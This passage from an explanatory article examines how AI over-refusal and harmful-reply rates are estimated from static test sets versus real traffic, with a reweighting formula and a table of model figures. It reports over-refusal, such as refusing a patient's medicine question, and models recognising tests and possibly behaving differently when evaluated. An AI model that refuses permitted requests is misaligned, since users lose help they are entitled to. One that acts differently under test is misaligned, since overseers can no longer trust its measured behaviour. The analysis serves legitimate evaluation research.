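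It's less clear how far this applies to refusal tests, which look more like ordinary chat. Beam's developers searched its reasoning and replies for statements that it was in a test. On their single-turn, multi-turn and agentic safety tests, such statements were about as common as on WildChat prompts. They were more common on jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developers consider this reaction potentially useful, and a real jailbreak could also provoke it. They also warn that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

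If a model recognised a refusal test, both measured error rates could be lower than the rates in real traffic. The model might refuse a harmful request that it would have answered for a real user. It might also answer a well-known trick question about killing a Python process but still refuse a patient's question about mixing two medicines. Training on similar prompts could have the same effect even if the model didn't recognise the test. A low error rate on a familiar test is therefore weaker evidence about real traffic than the same rate on prompts the model's developers had never seen.

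### Converting a test score into a traffic rate

Because test sets contain too many hard prompts, one obvious correction is to weight each kind of prompt by its share of the traffic:

over-refusal rate in traffic = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> × *r*<sub>k</sub>

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of benign requests that belong to group *k*, and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the share of that group that the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses 10% of hard benign prompts, which are 1% of benign traffic, and 0.05% of the rest. The over-refusal rate is

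0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.05% = 0.15%

A test set made up only of the hard prompts would have given 10%, almost 70 times as much.

The calculation depends on three numbers, and a static test set can provide at most one of them. The share of hard prompts has to be measured on real traffic. If that share were 0.5% instead of 1%, the over-refusal rate would be 0.10%, and if it were 2%, the rate would be 0.25%. Labellers could easily disagree enough about which prompts are hard to change the share by that much.

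The refusal rate on ordinary prompts also has to come from traffic. Even at 0.05%, it accounts for a third of the total over-refusal rate because ordinary prompts are so common. If the model refused 0.2% of them instead, the over-refusal rate would double to 0.30%. A test set about weapons and drugs would not reveal this, since the model may refuse ordinary prompts for different reasons, as happened with the fan fiction in the 2024 check.

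The test set is supposed to supply the 10% figure, but even that figure is valid only if the test's hard prompts resemble the ones users send. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the full *OR-Bench* set and 91% of its hard subset, and neither set is a sample of real traffic. If users' hard prompts were milder than the test's and the model refused only 2% of them, the over-refusal rate in the example would be 0.07%, less than half the estimate.

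OpenAI's figures show how badly a fixed conversion can fail for harmful content. Suppose that every hateful reply in ChatGPT answered a prompt as difficult as those in the hate category of Challenging Prompts. Dividing the rate in traffic by the test failure rate would then give the share of turns that contain such a prompt:

| | Test failure rate | Hateful replies per 100,000 turns | Implied share of turns with a difficult prompt |
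|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 18 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39 | 0.7% |

The conversion works only if the last column stays roughly constant, but it varies almost ninefold across four successive models in the same product. Users may have changed what they asked, but a change that large in seven months seems unlikely. More plausibly, many hateful replies came from prompts unlike those in the test, and the models' failure rates on the two kinds of prompt changed separately.

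Reweighting works much better if the hard prompts in the test set are a random sample of those in traffic. An analyst can draw them from the logs by stratified sampling and reuse them to test later models. The weights will slowly go out of date as users change, but the analyst can remeasure each stratum's share of traffic without replacing the prompts. The prompts also have to run in the same configuration as the product, because reweighting doesn't correct for differences in setup.

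### What static test sets do better

Williams and colleagues describe traditional evaluations as crucial for stress-testing and for tail risks, and some comparisons would be nearly impossible with traffic alone. Beam's test includes 30 single-turn harmful requests about biological weapons, as well as longer conversations. If such requests made up one turn in a million, a random sample would need about 30 million turns to contain 30 of them. Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of the harmful requests in this category, its lowest rate across the 15 categories, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused or redirected 24.4%. That difference is not visible in the WildChat refusal rates of 2.3% and 2.0%.

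Test designers also decide in advance which requests are benign, so the refusal rate on those requests is an over-refusal rate. Researchers don't have to find and label refusals in ordinary conversations. Critics can inspect a public test's prompts and dispute particular labels, which they can't do with a rate from private logs.

Developers can run a test set on a model that has no users yet, and because the prompts stay the same, they can isolate the effect of one change. Beam's developers increased the size of the model they used to teach it safe behaviour from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training method. On an early version of their test, the larger model's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower in relative terms, and its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. In traffic, changes in what users asked could easily have obscured the smaller effect. But the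 developers also used the test to guide decisions throughout training, so Beam's final score is probably somewhat flattering.

Fixed prompts also let anyone compare different companies' models without differences between their users affecting the rates, as they do in real traffic. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This pattern would be hard to see in any single company's logs.

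These advantages last only as long as the test stays unchanged and difficult. Anthropic routinely updates its tests, so its scores for older models differ from those in earlier system cards, and models are comparable only within one document. If a public test never changes, developers can train on its prompts, and it may become too easy for newer models, as *XSTEST* did for Llama 3. Cui and colleagues plan to prevent this by continuing to generate new prompts for *OR-Bench*, but scores on the old and new prompts won't be directly comparable unless someone runs the same models on both sets.
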